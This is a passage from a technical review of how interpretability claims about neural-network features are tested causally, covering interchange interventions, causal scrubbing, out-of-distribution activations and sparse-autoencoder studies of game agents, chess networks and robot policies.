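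An interchange intervention, which is activation patching guided by such an algorithm, can distinguish these possibilities. The researcher patches a value from a source input into the network's run on a base input. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". If Y₂ is instead taken from a source input whose second pair matches, the algorithm outputs "true". If the neurons assigned to Y₂ carry that variable, copying their values from the source should make the network output "true" as well.

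A network built by hand to follow the algorithm agreed with it on every such swap, including those that replaced both variables at once. Inspecting a trained network's weights does not show whether it uses the algorithm. The variables may also lie along directions that span many neurons. Distributed alignment search handles this by learning a rotation of the activations, so that the swaps act on directions instead of neurons.

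The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If an agent moves right 90% of the time whatever the researcher swaps, even an algorithm that always outputs "right" will score 90%. The informative swaps are therefore those for which the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the agent's action.

A swap should also leave unrelated behaviour alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test this in *RAVEL* with facts about cities. They run a language model on "Paris is in the continent of", with a feature set to its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature encodes the city's continent, the model should answer "Asia". With the same swap on "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French". A feature's score is its average success on the two requirements. Putting the "end wall" value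 into a frame without a wall should make the invented agent act as it does near the wall, without changing how it deals with an enemy.

Huang and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders fit this scheme only imperfectly, because changing a feature cleanly requires converting activations into features and back with zero reconstruction error.

Testing the steps between the feature and the action requires another intervention. Suppose the claim is that the wall feature works by suppressing the "obstacle, so jump" feature. The researcher ablates the wall feature but holds the obstacle feature at its value from before the ablation. If the whole effect runs through that step, the probability of moving right should return to 0.90. If it stays at 0.55, the proposed pathway is wrong. For larger circuits, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out similar tests of whether a proposed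 circuit preserves the behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to that circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

These methods test only the explanations that researchers propose. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong correspondences may miss a causal structure that is there. Too much freedom in choosing the correspondence is also a problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the correspondence is simple, such as one feature for one variable, and when the researcher chose it before seeing the test results.

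### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually checks a few variables at a time. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. An explanation implies which activations can be replaced without affecting the behaviour. The method makes as many of those replacements as it can and measures how well the network still performs.

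The post illustrates this with a network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, component D combines their results by computing whether either check succeeded, and component C doesn't matter. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. B's activations are not interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm works back from the output, replacing each component's activation with a random one that the hypothesis allows.

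Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. They scored performance so that the intact model gets 100% and a model tested against shuffled answers gets 0%. Two less detailed versions of their explanation kept 88% and 84% of the performance. The most detailed version kept 72%, since each added claim permits more replacements. In a second model, they studied induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The standard simple explanation kept only 35% of the performance, and they reached 86% only after adding several more routes for information to the explanation. Without this test, the simple explanation could easily have passed for complete.

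The researchers replaced activations with real ones from other inputs because "this component doesn't matter" usually means that later layers don't use the particular value it has on this input. Those layers may still rely on the component having a normal range of values, and setting it to zero or to its average removes that range as well. Zero is less strange for a sparse feature, which is inactive most of the time, but it may still be unnatural when the rest of the activation clearly represents a wall.

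Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If the coin and the end wall always appear in the same frames, "coin ahead" and "end wall ahead" permit the same replacements and receive the same score. The causal scrubbing post also describes cases in which a false or incomplete explanation gets a good score, such as when it leaves out a mechanism that was hurting performance on the chosen data.

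Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented under it that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He thought researchers should judge their techniques by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on very small models. Many game agents are small too, so his pessimism may apply less to them than to language models.

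### Activations outside the normal range

All these tests assume that a network in an altered state still works in its usual way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily that assumption fails. If the normal activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues also found shifts away from normal activations in three methods applied to real language models, including sparse-autoencoder reconstruction and distributed alignment search.

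Some of these shifts are harmless because they occur in directions that don't affect later layers. The worrying shifts activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In their small example with two classes, A and B, adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the network output A. But in one of the two cases, that output comes entirely from a unit that is never active on a real A input. The experiment seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis, although the network never produces A this way without the intervention.

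Liu and Chen tested how well one can detect interventions that succeed through pathways a model doesn't normally use. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that did nothing on the test prompts, then switched them off after an intervention to see whether the result had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far an altered activation lies from normal ones did worse than guessing at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway. Those interventions tended to produce activations closer to normal than the others did.

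In a better test, Liu and Chen held later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but not reliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges, so the problem may be rare in practice. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of one method's successes on a grammar task showed this dependence. But Liu and Chen had deliberately barred that method from using the direction they had already found for the genuine signal. They didn't test clamped sparse-autoencoder features or game agents.

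Extreme clamping is especially open to this objection. Geiger and colleagues point out that a researcher can steer a model with a direction whose value is the same on every real input. Pushing along that direction may control the output well, but the direction can't explain why the model responds differently to different inputs. For an agent, it is safer to clamp a feature to values recorded on real frames and to repeat the test in varied situations. Grant and colleagues recommend varying the situation because an intervention that looks harmless in one context can change behaviour in another.

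### From one action to a whole episode

In a closed-loop test, a small effect per step can reach most episodes. Suppose an intervention changes 5% of actions, and each step has the same independent chance of a change. The probability that a 20-step episode contains at least one changed action is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So an intervention that leaves 95% of actions alone would affect about 64% of episodes. With 100 steps, the figure would be over 99%.

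Real changes in action are unlikely to be independent, because a feature for the end wall matters mostly near the end of a level, and one unusual action can lead to a series of unusual situations. With 20-step episodes, changing 5% of actions could affect only 5% of episodes if the changes all fell in the same few, or every episode if each contained one change. The rate per step is the same in both cases, so researchers have to count the affected episodes.

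A changed action may also make no difference to the outcome. Jumping one step late usually doesn't matter on flat ground, but it can end the episode at the edge of a pit. In the invented example, suppose the agent needs ten moves to the right to finish the level, and any other action leaves it where it is. With a 0.90 probability of moving right at each step, it finishes in about 11 steps on average. Ablating the feature lowers the probability to 0.55 and raises the average to about 18 steps. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent will still almost always finish, despite the large effect on each action, but with a limit of 15 it will usually fail.

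To test the explanation over whole episodes, the researcher therefore runs the same levels with the intervention, without it and with a control change of equal size, and compares success, return and the agent's paths. If the agent fails only with the intervention, the researcher needs to check where the paths first diverged. Turning back at the wall supports "end wall ahead" as an explanation for why the agent normally keeps going, but jumping into a pit halfway through the level may show only that the intervention disrupted its play.

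## Observational studies: labelling an agent's features from its episodes

In most studies of agents' features, researchers first record a trained agent's activations as it plays, then label each feature from the frames on which that feature is most active. This can give good evidence of what a feature detects but much weaker evidence that the agent acts on it, so the strength of the explanation depends on what else the researchers check.

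### Objects in CoinRun

In 2020, a team of researchers trained a small convolutional network to play CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps and tried to label the features it had learned. They didn't use a sparse autoencoder, but they checked their labels more thoroughly than most. The network had no memory, and its input was a single 64-by-64-pixel image with the agent's speed shown in a corner. Since the coin was the only reward, the network's value estimate was in effect its estimated chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

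The researchers worked mainly with one layer of 32 channels. A channel is one of the maps that a convolutional layer computes over the whole image. They wanted to know how much each channel contributed to the value estimate at each position. One could multiply the channel's activation by the output's sensitivity to it, but that sensitivity may change as the activation grows. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the sensitivity along a straight path from zero to the actual activation:

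attribution = activation × average sensitivity along the path

Suppose the value estimate stays at 0 until an activation reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit. At an activation of 3, the estimate has risen by 2. The sensitivity at that point is 1, so multiplying it by the activation gives 3, which is too high. The average sensitivity between 0 and 3 is 2/3, and multiplying that by the activation gives the correct answer, 2.

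The researchers reduced these attributions to a few features using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns. They factorized the attributions rather than the activations, so a channel that responded strongly but had no effect on the value estimate would drop out. A standard sparse autoencoder would not filter out such a channel. The researchers then labelled each pattern by hand from the image patches that activated it most. They found patterns for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, and one that covered both the agent and enemies moving right. Most patterns were close to single channels, so there may have been little superposition to undo in this layer.

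The coin feature also responded to the speed indicator when the agent was moving right at full speed. Someone who looked only at the patches with coins would have missed this.

The trained agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers examined some failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted into it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers picked these cases by hand, and unlucky sampling of actions often contributed to the failures. They also found errors in the value estimate. The estimate once rose from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network detected a curved shape in the background as a coin, and once fell from 94% to 85%, apparently because it detected the crouching agent as a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's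 behaviour.

To test two of the labels, the researchers changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the feature's direction. They then had each network play 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
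| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Over whole episodes, each edit mostly caused the kind of failure its label predicts, which is strong evidence for both labels. The rise in collisions with right-moving enemies may be partly due to enemies that turn around. But the edits left the agent with some ability to avoid these hazards. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them on 32.20% of levels, so removing the feature produced only about 39% of the extra failures that invisibility did. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

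The evidence for the coin feature is weaker because the edits didn't cover it. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. The researchers point out that a network that should raise its estimate by 2% at that point could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Networks of either kind would give the same estimates on all such levels, but different ones if someone moved the coin.

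Variety in the training levels seemed essential for finding interpretable features. With only 100 training levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose very smoothly, probably because the network had memorised how long each level takes. Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels. They judged an average of 20% of features interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, though. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The team proposed that interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level of abstraction, but considered this highly unproven.

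### Ms. Pac-Man

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie applied a sparse autoencoder to an agent that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimated the return that would follow each of nine joystick positions. The agent took the action with the highest estimate, so it had no separate actor. It trained on 20,000 games and then played 20,000 more to supply activations. The autoencoder had 2,048 features for a layer of 512 neurons and kept the 50 strongest on each frame.

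In this design, only a weighted sum separates the layer from the output. A feature with strength z and direction d therefore adds

z × (w · d)

to the estimate for an action whose output weights are w. The weights alone show how each feature shifts the estimates, which is a real advantage over most observational studies. A shift may still not change the action. If the estimates for "up" and "left" are 210 and 200, a feature that adds 5 to "left" makes no difference to the move.

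One feature, active on 1.05% of frames, responded when the player was travelling left along the bottom of the screen. It pushed the agent towards going up or continuing left rather than turning back, which makes sense because the player has already eaten the dots behind it. Another was active on 2.39% of frames, when the player was losing its last life. It pushed the agent towards moving up and to the right, but by then the joystick has no effect.

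DuPlessie takes this as a sign that the network learned a concept that did not benefit it in training. The concept was no use for scoring points, but a Q-network learns to predict returns, and recognising that no more points are coming would make its predictions more accurate. The feature may therefore have helped the network in training without ever affecting the game. A feature can have an accurate label, such as "losing the last life", and shift the network's output without explaining anything about how the agent plays.

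### Features that never activate

*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) extended the work to 24 networks, each with its own autoencoder. The networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. About 70% to 85% of the features in each dictionary were never active in a sample of 2,500 games, and 17 of the 24 dictionaries had fewer working features than the layer had neurons.

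This makes the remaining features harder to interpret. With 50 features active on every frame, each of 450 working features is active on 11% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features active on more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable. The activity is uneven, so many features still fall below that level. Most of the features that DuPlessie expected to be interpretable were, but a large minority weren't. One feature was usually active when the agent was heading for a power-up in the top right corner, but was sometimes active when the agent could eat a nearby ghost. The autoencoder had combined the two situations in one feature even though it had over a thousand unused features.

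The paper's main claim is that the number of working features predicts how well the agent plays. The worst agents tended to have dictionaries with very few or very many working features, and the best tended to have a moderate number. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points explained 33% of the variation in score (p = 0.0146). DuPlessie suggests the autoencoders may be capturing something like the true number of features the game requires.

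That is a lot to conclude from 24 networks that all played the same game and whose dictionaries all had the same size and number of active features. The curve leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and it has not been tested on the scores of new networks. If the curve was chosen over a straight line after the data had been examined, the p-value is also too low.

Another, simpler explanation is that the number of working features reflects the situations an agent encounters rather than how it decides. Each autoencoder was trained on games played by its own network. An agent that is caught early encounters few situations, which could leave many features unused, while an erratic agent may encounter many unusual situations. Training all 24 autoencoders on activations from one fixed set of frames would help separate these explanations.

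Unused features can also result from the scale of the activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 50% to 95% of features go unused in many networks, especially in biology and vision. It traces this to a few dimensions whose values are large on every input, which can make most features permanently inactive before training starts. Identical autoencoders had almost no unused features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. This difference isn't evidence that proteins involve fewer concepts than text, and the number of working features in a Q-network's dictionary may likewise not reflect how many concepts the network uses.

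### A game with a hidden rule

In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent moves coloured shapes from a board into four buckets, and a rule that it can't see determines which moves the game accepts. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small transformer on two such rules:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
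| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The transformer first imitated successful moves from a scripted program and then learned from reward. Each shape belongs in a different bucket under each rule, so the agent has to guess on its first move, and it can work out the rule if that move is rejected. In the example episodes, the trained agent tried rule 2 first and switched to rule 1 if the game rejected the move. Its weights were fixed by then, so it must have inferred the rule from the moves and feedback in its input.

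Tan and colleagues measured how well the autoencoder's features covered concepts such as "chooses a circle" or "chooses bucket 2". For each feature and concept, they calculated precision, the share of the decisions where the feature was active in which the concept was also present. For each concept, they then selected every feature with precision above a threshold and measured how often at least one of those features was active when the concept was present. At a threshold of 80%, the selected features covered 78.5% of decisions for shapes and 100% for buckets.

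Perfect coverage of the buckets means less because the selected features were also active on many other decisions. Only 51.3% of the decisions on which any selected feature was active belonged to the right bucket. This can happen even if every feature is at least 80% precise. Suppose two features are active on the same 80 decisions in the right bucket, and each is also active on 20 decisions outside it, with no overlap between the two sets of 20. Each feature has a precision of 80%, but together they are active on 120 decisions, of which only 80, or 67%, are in the right bucket.

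Very specific features can also inflate the measure. A feature active on a single decision is 100% precise for whichever bucket the agent chose there. With enough features like that, a dictionary could cover every decision without a general feature for any bucket. The researchers computed coverage over 10,000 samples and describe a feature numbered 8720, so the dictionary was large enough for this to be a concern. They acknowledge that grouping features can hide redundancy.

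A more basic problem is how they trained the autoencoder. Its loss was

‖x − x̂‖² + β(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …) + 0.1 × ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. In the third, ℓ is the policy's list of action logits, the scores it turns into probabilities, and G is a linear layer that learns to predict the logits from the features. So the researchers trained the autoencoder partly to predict the action, then tested whether its features matched the action.

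The extra term can change which dictionary the autoencoder learns. If two codes reconstruct an activation equally well, the loss is lower for the one from which G better predicts the action. The term can't add information that the activation lacks, since the features come only from the activation. And because G isn't part of the policy, the policy may compute its choice from other directions even if G predicts that choice very well from these features.

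Bricken and colleagues could treat a feature's effect on the output as independent evidence for its label, because they didn't use the output to train their autoencoder. Here the evidence isn't independent, because the third term brings the output into training. Training the same autoencoder with that term set to zero would show how much of the coverage depends on it. Some coverage would probably remain, because the activations include those from the point where the policy selects a bucket, and these must encode the choice in some form.

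Tan and colleagues also interpret individual features as parts of a strategy. One feature was active at the start of episodes when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. They connect it with the agent trying one rule before it gets feedback, but the feature could equally represent "circle to bucket 1" or "first move". A feature for the belief that rule 2 applies should also be active when the agent puts a star in bucket 3 or a square in bucket 0, and inactive when it puts a star in bucket 1. The features described in the paper track particular shapes and buckets, which is good evidence that the dictionary represents the agent's moves, but not that it represents a belief about the rule.

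### Predicting a robot's failures

Other researchers label features by how the episode ends. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA, a vision-language-action robot policy trained by imitation, on ten simulated household tasks with 50 starting positions each. Of the 500 episodes, 51.6% succeeded, and the rest ran to the limit of 520 steps. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the network's first-layer activations, averaged over the parts of the camera image. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from each feature's average strength over the previous 40 steps.

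The classifier's score, known as AUROC, is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed episode a higher risk of failure than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. On held-out episodes, the classifier scored 0.81 using the features and 0.80 using the raw activations. The autoencoder had therefore kept most of the information about the outcome, but its features weren't clearly better than the raw activations for predicting it.

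Much of that information could simply be which task the robot was doing. The policy succeeded on 80% of attempts to put a book in a desk caddy but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. The published success rates imply that ranking all 500 episodes using only the task's failure rate would score about 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the features in the first 80 steps. The comparison is rough because the classifier's scores come from frames in held-out episodes, but it suggests that the early predictions may depend largely on recognising the moka pots. Time also helps to predict failure, because successful episodes end early and nearly all the late frames come from failures. The paper's baseline accounts for time but not for the task.

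Rogers and colleagues also checked whether a warning would come early enough to be useful. They restored the simulator to saved moments in failed episodes and let the policy try again four times from each to estimate its chance of success. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which this estimate stayed at or below 10%. Before that point, the features distinguished failures from successes with a score of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). An alarm set to catch 88% of failures in time also went off in 64% of successful episodes. A stricter alarm went off in only 14% of successful episodes but caught just 33% of failures in time.

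To find features associated with failure, the researchers took the 30 episodes in which each feature was most active. For four features, 29 of the 30 episodes failed. Three of these features had all of their top episodes in the moka pot task, where we would expect about 26 of 30 to fail anyway. The fourth, feature 480, is more interesting because its top episodes came from four tasks. It tended to be active while the robot was almost motionless near an object it was supposed to move. In a test on held-out clips, automatically written labels did better than shuffled ones on average, but individual labels varied a lot in quality.

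"Stuck near the object" is a useful description of how the robot fails, but it doesn't explain why the robot got stuck, and a robot that stays stuck until time runs out has failed by definition. Sudden jumps in the predicted chance of failure also mostly came late, with 83% of them after the estimated chance of recovery had fallen to 10% or less. Rogers and colleagues say these features are better understood as markers of an outcome than as its causes. A marker may be enough for stopping a robot before it wastes more time, but fixing the policy requires knowing the cause.

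### Chess networks

Chess is a good place to look for features that represent plans, because the best programs search through future moves. AlphaZero and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero combine a neural network with a tree search. The network outputs candidate moves and estimates who is winning, the search explores the promising sequences of moves, and the network learns from the results of games against itself.

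Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, tried to isolate such plans in Leela. From each starting position, he took one position from a strong line of play and one from a weaker line. He gave the autoencoder each of these together with the starting position, and divided the features into two groups, c for what the lines share and d for what differs between them. Besides the usual terms, the loss included

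‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where + marks the strong line and − the weak one. The first term is small when the shared features are equal on both lines. The second multiplies the paired d features together, so it is small when each is active on at most one line.

A linear classifier using the d features identified positions from strong lines with only 57.5% precision, where guessing on a balanced set would give 50%. The hand-picked examples include features that seem to respond to the safety of pieces and to threats by rooks. But Poupart also reports features that responded mainly to one corner of the board or to a single line of play, like entries in a lookup table. The paper gives plausible chess labels for some features but little evidence that the features represent plans.

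More recent work checks features against many known concepts. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on Maia-2, a network trained on human games rather than through reward. It measured how well the best single feature identified each of 93 labelled chess concepts. This tests detection better than a few striking boards do. But picking the best of 16,384 features will produce some good matches by luck, so a match should also hold on positions that weren't used to choose the feature.

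Decision transformers, which learn to choose actions by predicting them from recorded episodes, seem to have received little attention of this kind. The closest work is on transformers that solve mazes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) trained decision trees to predict, from the autoencoder's features, whether two cells of a maze were connected. The trees identified the relevant features for each connection, including combinations of features that one model used to represent a connection, which a search for a single feature per connection could have missed.

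### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also compared strong and weak lines of play, but tested the resulting concepts in a very different way. They didn't train an autoencoder. For each concept, they looked for a direction v in AlphaZero's activations with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

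at every step, where z⁺ is the activation on the line AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ the activation on a worse one. They used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, to favour ideas learned late in training.

A direction that satisfies these conditions for one position may be useless elsewhere. The researchers therefore tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating it. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less. Keeping only the concepts that could be taught this way removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also required concepts to be better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the candidates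 survived, so it is risky to present a dictionary's best-looking features without any such filter.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement was one puzzle. Together, the players went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24. Because the test compared each player only with their own earlier score, it can't rule out that the later puzzles were easier, or that the players learned AlphaZero's general style rather than the specific concepts. The training of the earlier AlphaZero version had a control for this.

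Still, teaching is a harder test than labelling, because a label can fit the examples that suggested it, whereas the grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves in positions they hadn't seen. They could do this without naming the concept, which matters if AlphaZero's ideas don't correspond to existing chess terms. Success would support the claim that a concept helps people predict AlphaZero's play, but it wouldn't show that AlphaZero uses the direction v to choose its moves, because v might only pick out positions where such moves are good. Schut and colleagues therefore also strengthened directions for known strategic themes inside the network, and the network solved more puzzles on those themes.

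### Situation, intention and action

The Ms. Pac-Man feature for travelling left along the bottom of the screen could represent at least three things: the player's position, a plan to clear the bottom row, or the next joystick move. These occur together in recorded games because the policy takes the agent to that row and then chooses the same kind of move there. The three labels are therefore as hard to tell apart as "coin ahead" and "end wall ahead" on levels where the coin always lies against the wall. The problem tends to get worse as the agent learns its task better, because its choices become more consistent.

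A researcher can separate some of these possibilities without changing the network. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiments, the game repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time, regardless of which action the network selected. On those frames, a feature for the selected move should follow the network's selection, while a feature for the direction of travel should follow how Ms. Pac-Man actually moves. In the Game of Hidden Rules, a researcher could vary the evidence about the rule by showing the agent the same board after different feedback.

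An intention is harder to separate from the action it leads to, because the same activations normally produce both. A feature that is active whenever the agent is about to turn left may help cause the turn, or it may be a by-product of a decision made elsewhere in the network. More episodes of the same kind won't show which, because the turn follows the feature either way.

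## Intervention studies: changing features while the agent acts

Changing a feature while the agent acts can help separate a cause of its behaviour from a by-product. Researchers have tried this with a maze-playing agent and several robot policies. Changing a single feature can redirect the whole episode, but the new behaviour doesn't always match the feature's label.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

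In an early test, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the channels of a maze agent's network directly, without a sparse autoencoder. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent by rewarding it for reaching cheese, which during training was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

When the cheese was away from the corner, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. That distance helped predict the outcome even after controlling for the number of steps, although the agent can't walk through walls.

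A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the maps and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity of these channels with their activity from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice largely, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

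A second comparison was less favourable. It averaged the change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a clearly larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But if these channels carried only its location, the 0.88% should have been close to zero. Mini and colleagues concede that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have picked channels with large effects in general.

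They also set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5. The agent then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities of the t moves along the shortest path to the target and calculated their geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Averaged over all squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the result was 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. On a ten-step path, a value of 0.695 means the agent has about a 2.6% chance (0.695¹⁰) of making all ten moves without a mistake. It can turn back after a wrong move, so it should arrive more often than that, but these values are not success rates and don't show how often. The researchers had also removed the cheese from these mazes, so it couldn't counteract the edits.

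The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues took the difference between the layer's activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector didn't change how often the agent went for the cheese. "Cheese at this spot" is therefore a better label for the vector than "how much the agent wants cheese". Adding to the agent's desire for cheese should have made a difference, but a stronger signal that cheese is present may add nothing when the cheese is already visible. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about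 two squares of the original place.

### Steering robot policies

The robot policies are vision-language-action policies, which learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, not from reward. Researchers have also steered such policies without a sparse autoencoder. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon and colleagues (2025) translated the activity of feed-forward layers into words from the model's vocabulary and found directions for how fast and which way the robot moves. They used these to change the behaviour of two policies in simulation and on a physical robot arm. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used linear models to read and adjust chosen features. Steering a robot with a sparse-autoencoder feature is therefore evidence that the feature has an effect, but not that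 a sparse autoencoder is needed to find it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) studies two policies, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. OpenVLA outputs each movement as tokens, as a language model outputs words. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone and a smaller action expert that turns the backbone's output into movements. At each step, the backbone produces several hundred vectors, mostly for patches of the camera images. Swann and colleagues averaged these into one vector and trained a dictionary of 2,048 features, with 100 active at a time.

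Feature 128 was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. Feature 1902 was active while the robot carried an object, and became stronger near the destination. The researchers added each feature's direction to all the backbone's vectors from the tenth step of an episode onwards, in three simulated tasks per feature. With feature 128 added, the robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. With feature 1902 added, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

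These behaviours fit the labels well, and general disruption would be unlikely to produce them. But there are only a few cases, and the main results don't include success rates or a comparison with random directions. Swann and colleagues also report that many features with clean activation patterns had little or unpredictable effect when used for steering. They note that Khan and colleagues had earlier steered a policy with a sparse autoencoder, but changed many features at once and didn't check whether those features were interpretable.

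### Objects or places

Policies that succeed on more than 90% of attempts in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, can fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, therefore ask whether a policy heads for the object or for its original position. They argue that steering one feature can't distinguish these possibilities, because the object and the position coincided during training, like the coin and the wall in CoinRun.

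In one experiment, researchers recorded a policy's activations during a successful episode of task A and wrote them into the network while the policy performed a different task, B. In π0.5, at every step, they overwrote the activations at all 50 action positions in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. The arm followed the path from task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed the scene for task B. They conclude that the network runs a motor program tied to coordinates.

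This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Swann and colleagues report that the action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are probably the last two. By then, even a policy that locates objects perfectly would have turned "pick up the bowl" into particular movements, with almost no computation left to adapt them to a new scene. The result is good evidence that late activations specify movements, but earlier layers may still represent objects. The same problem affects the test on a physical arm. The researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded place, and in all 50 trials the arm carried out the grasp and release tied to the recorded position, just as it would if it were replaying recorded movements.

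In two other policies, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, 52.1% and 57.0% of actions were more similar to the one from task A than to the one from task B, leaving out near ties. At about 50%, the actions resemble A and B equally often, so the injection disrupted task B without reliably replacing it with task A.

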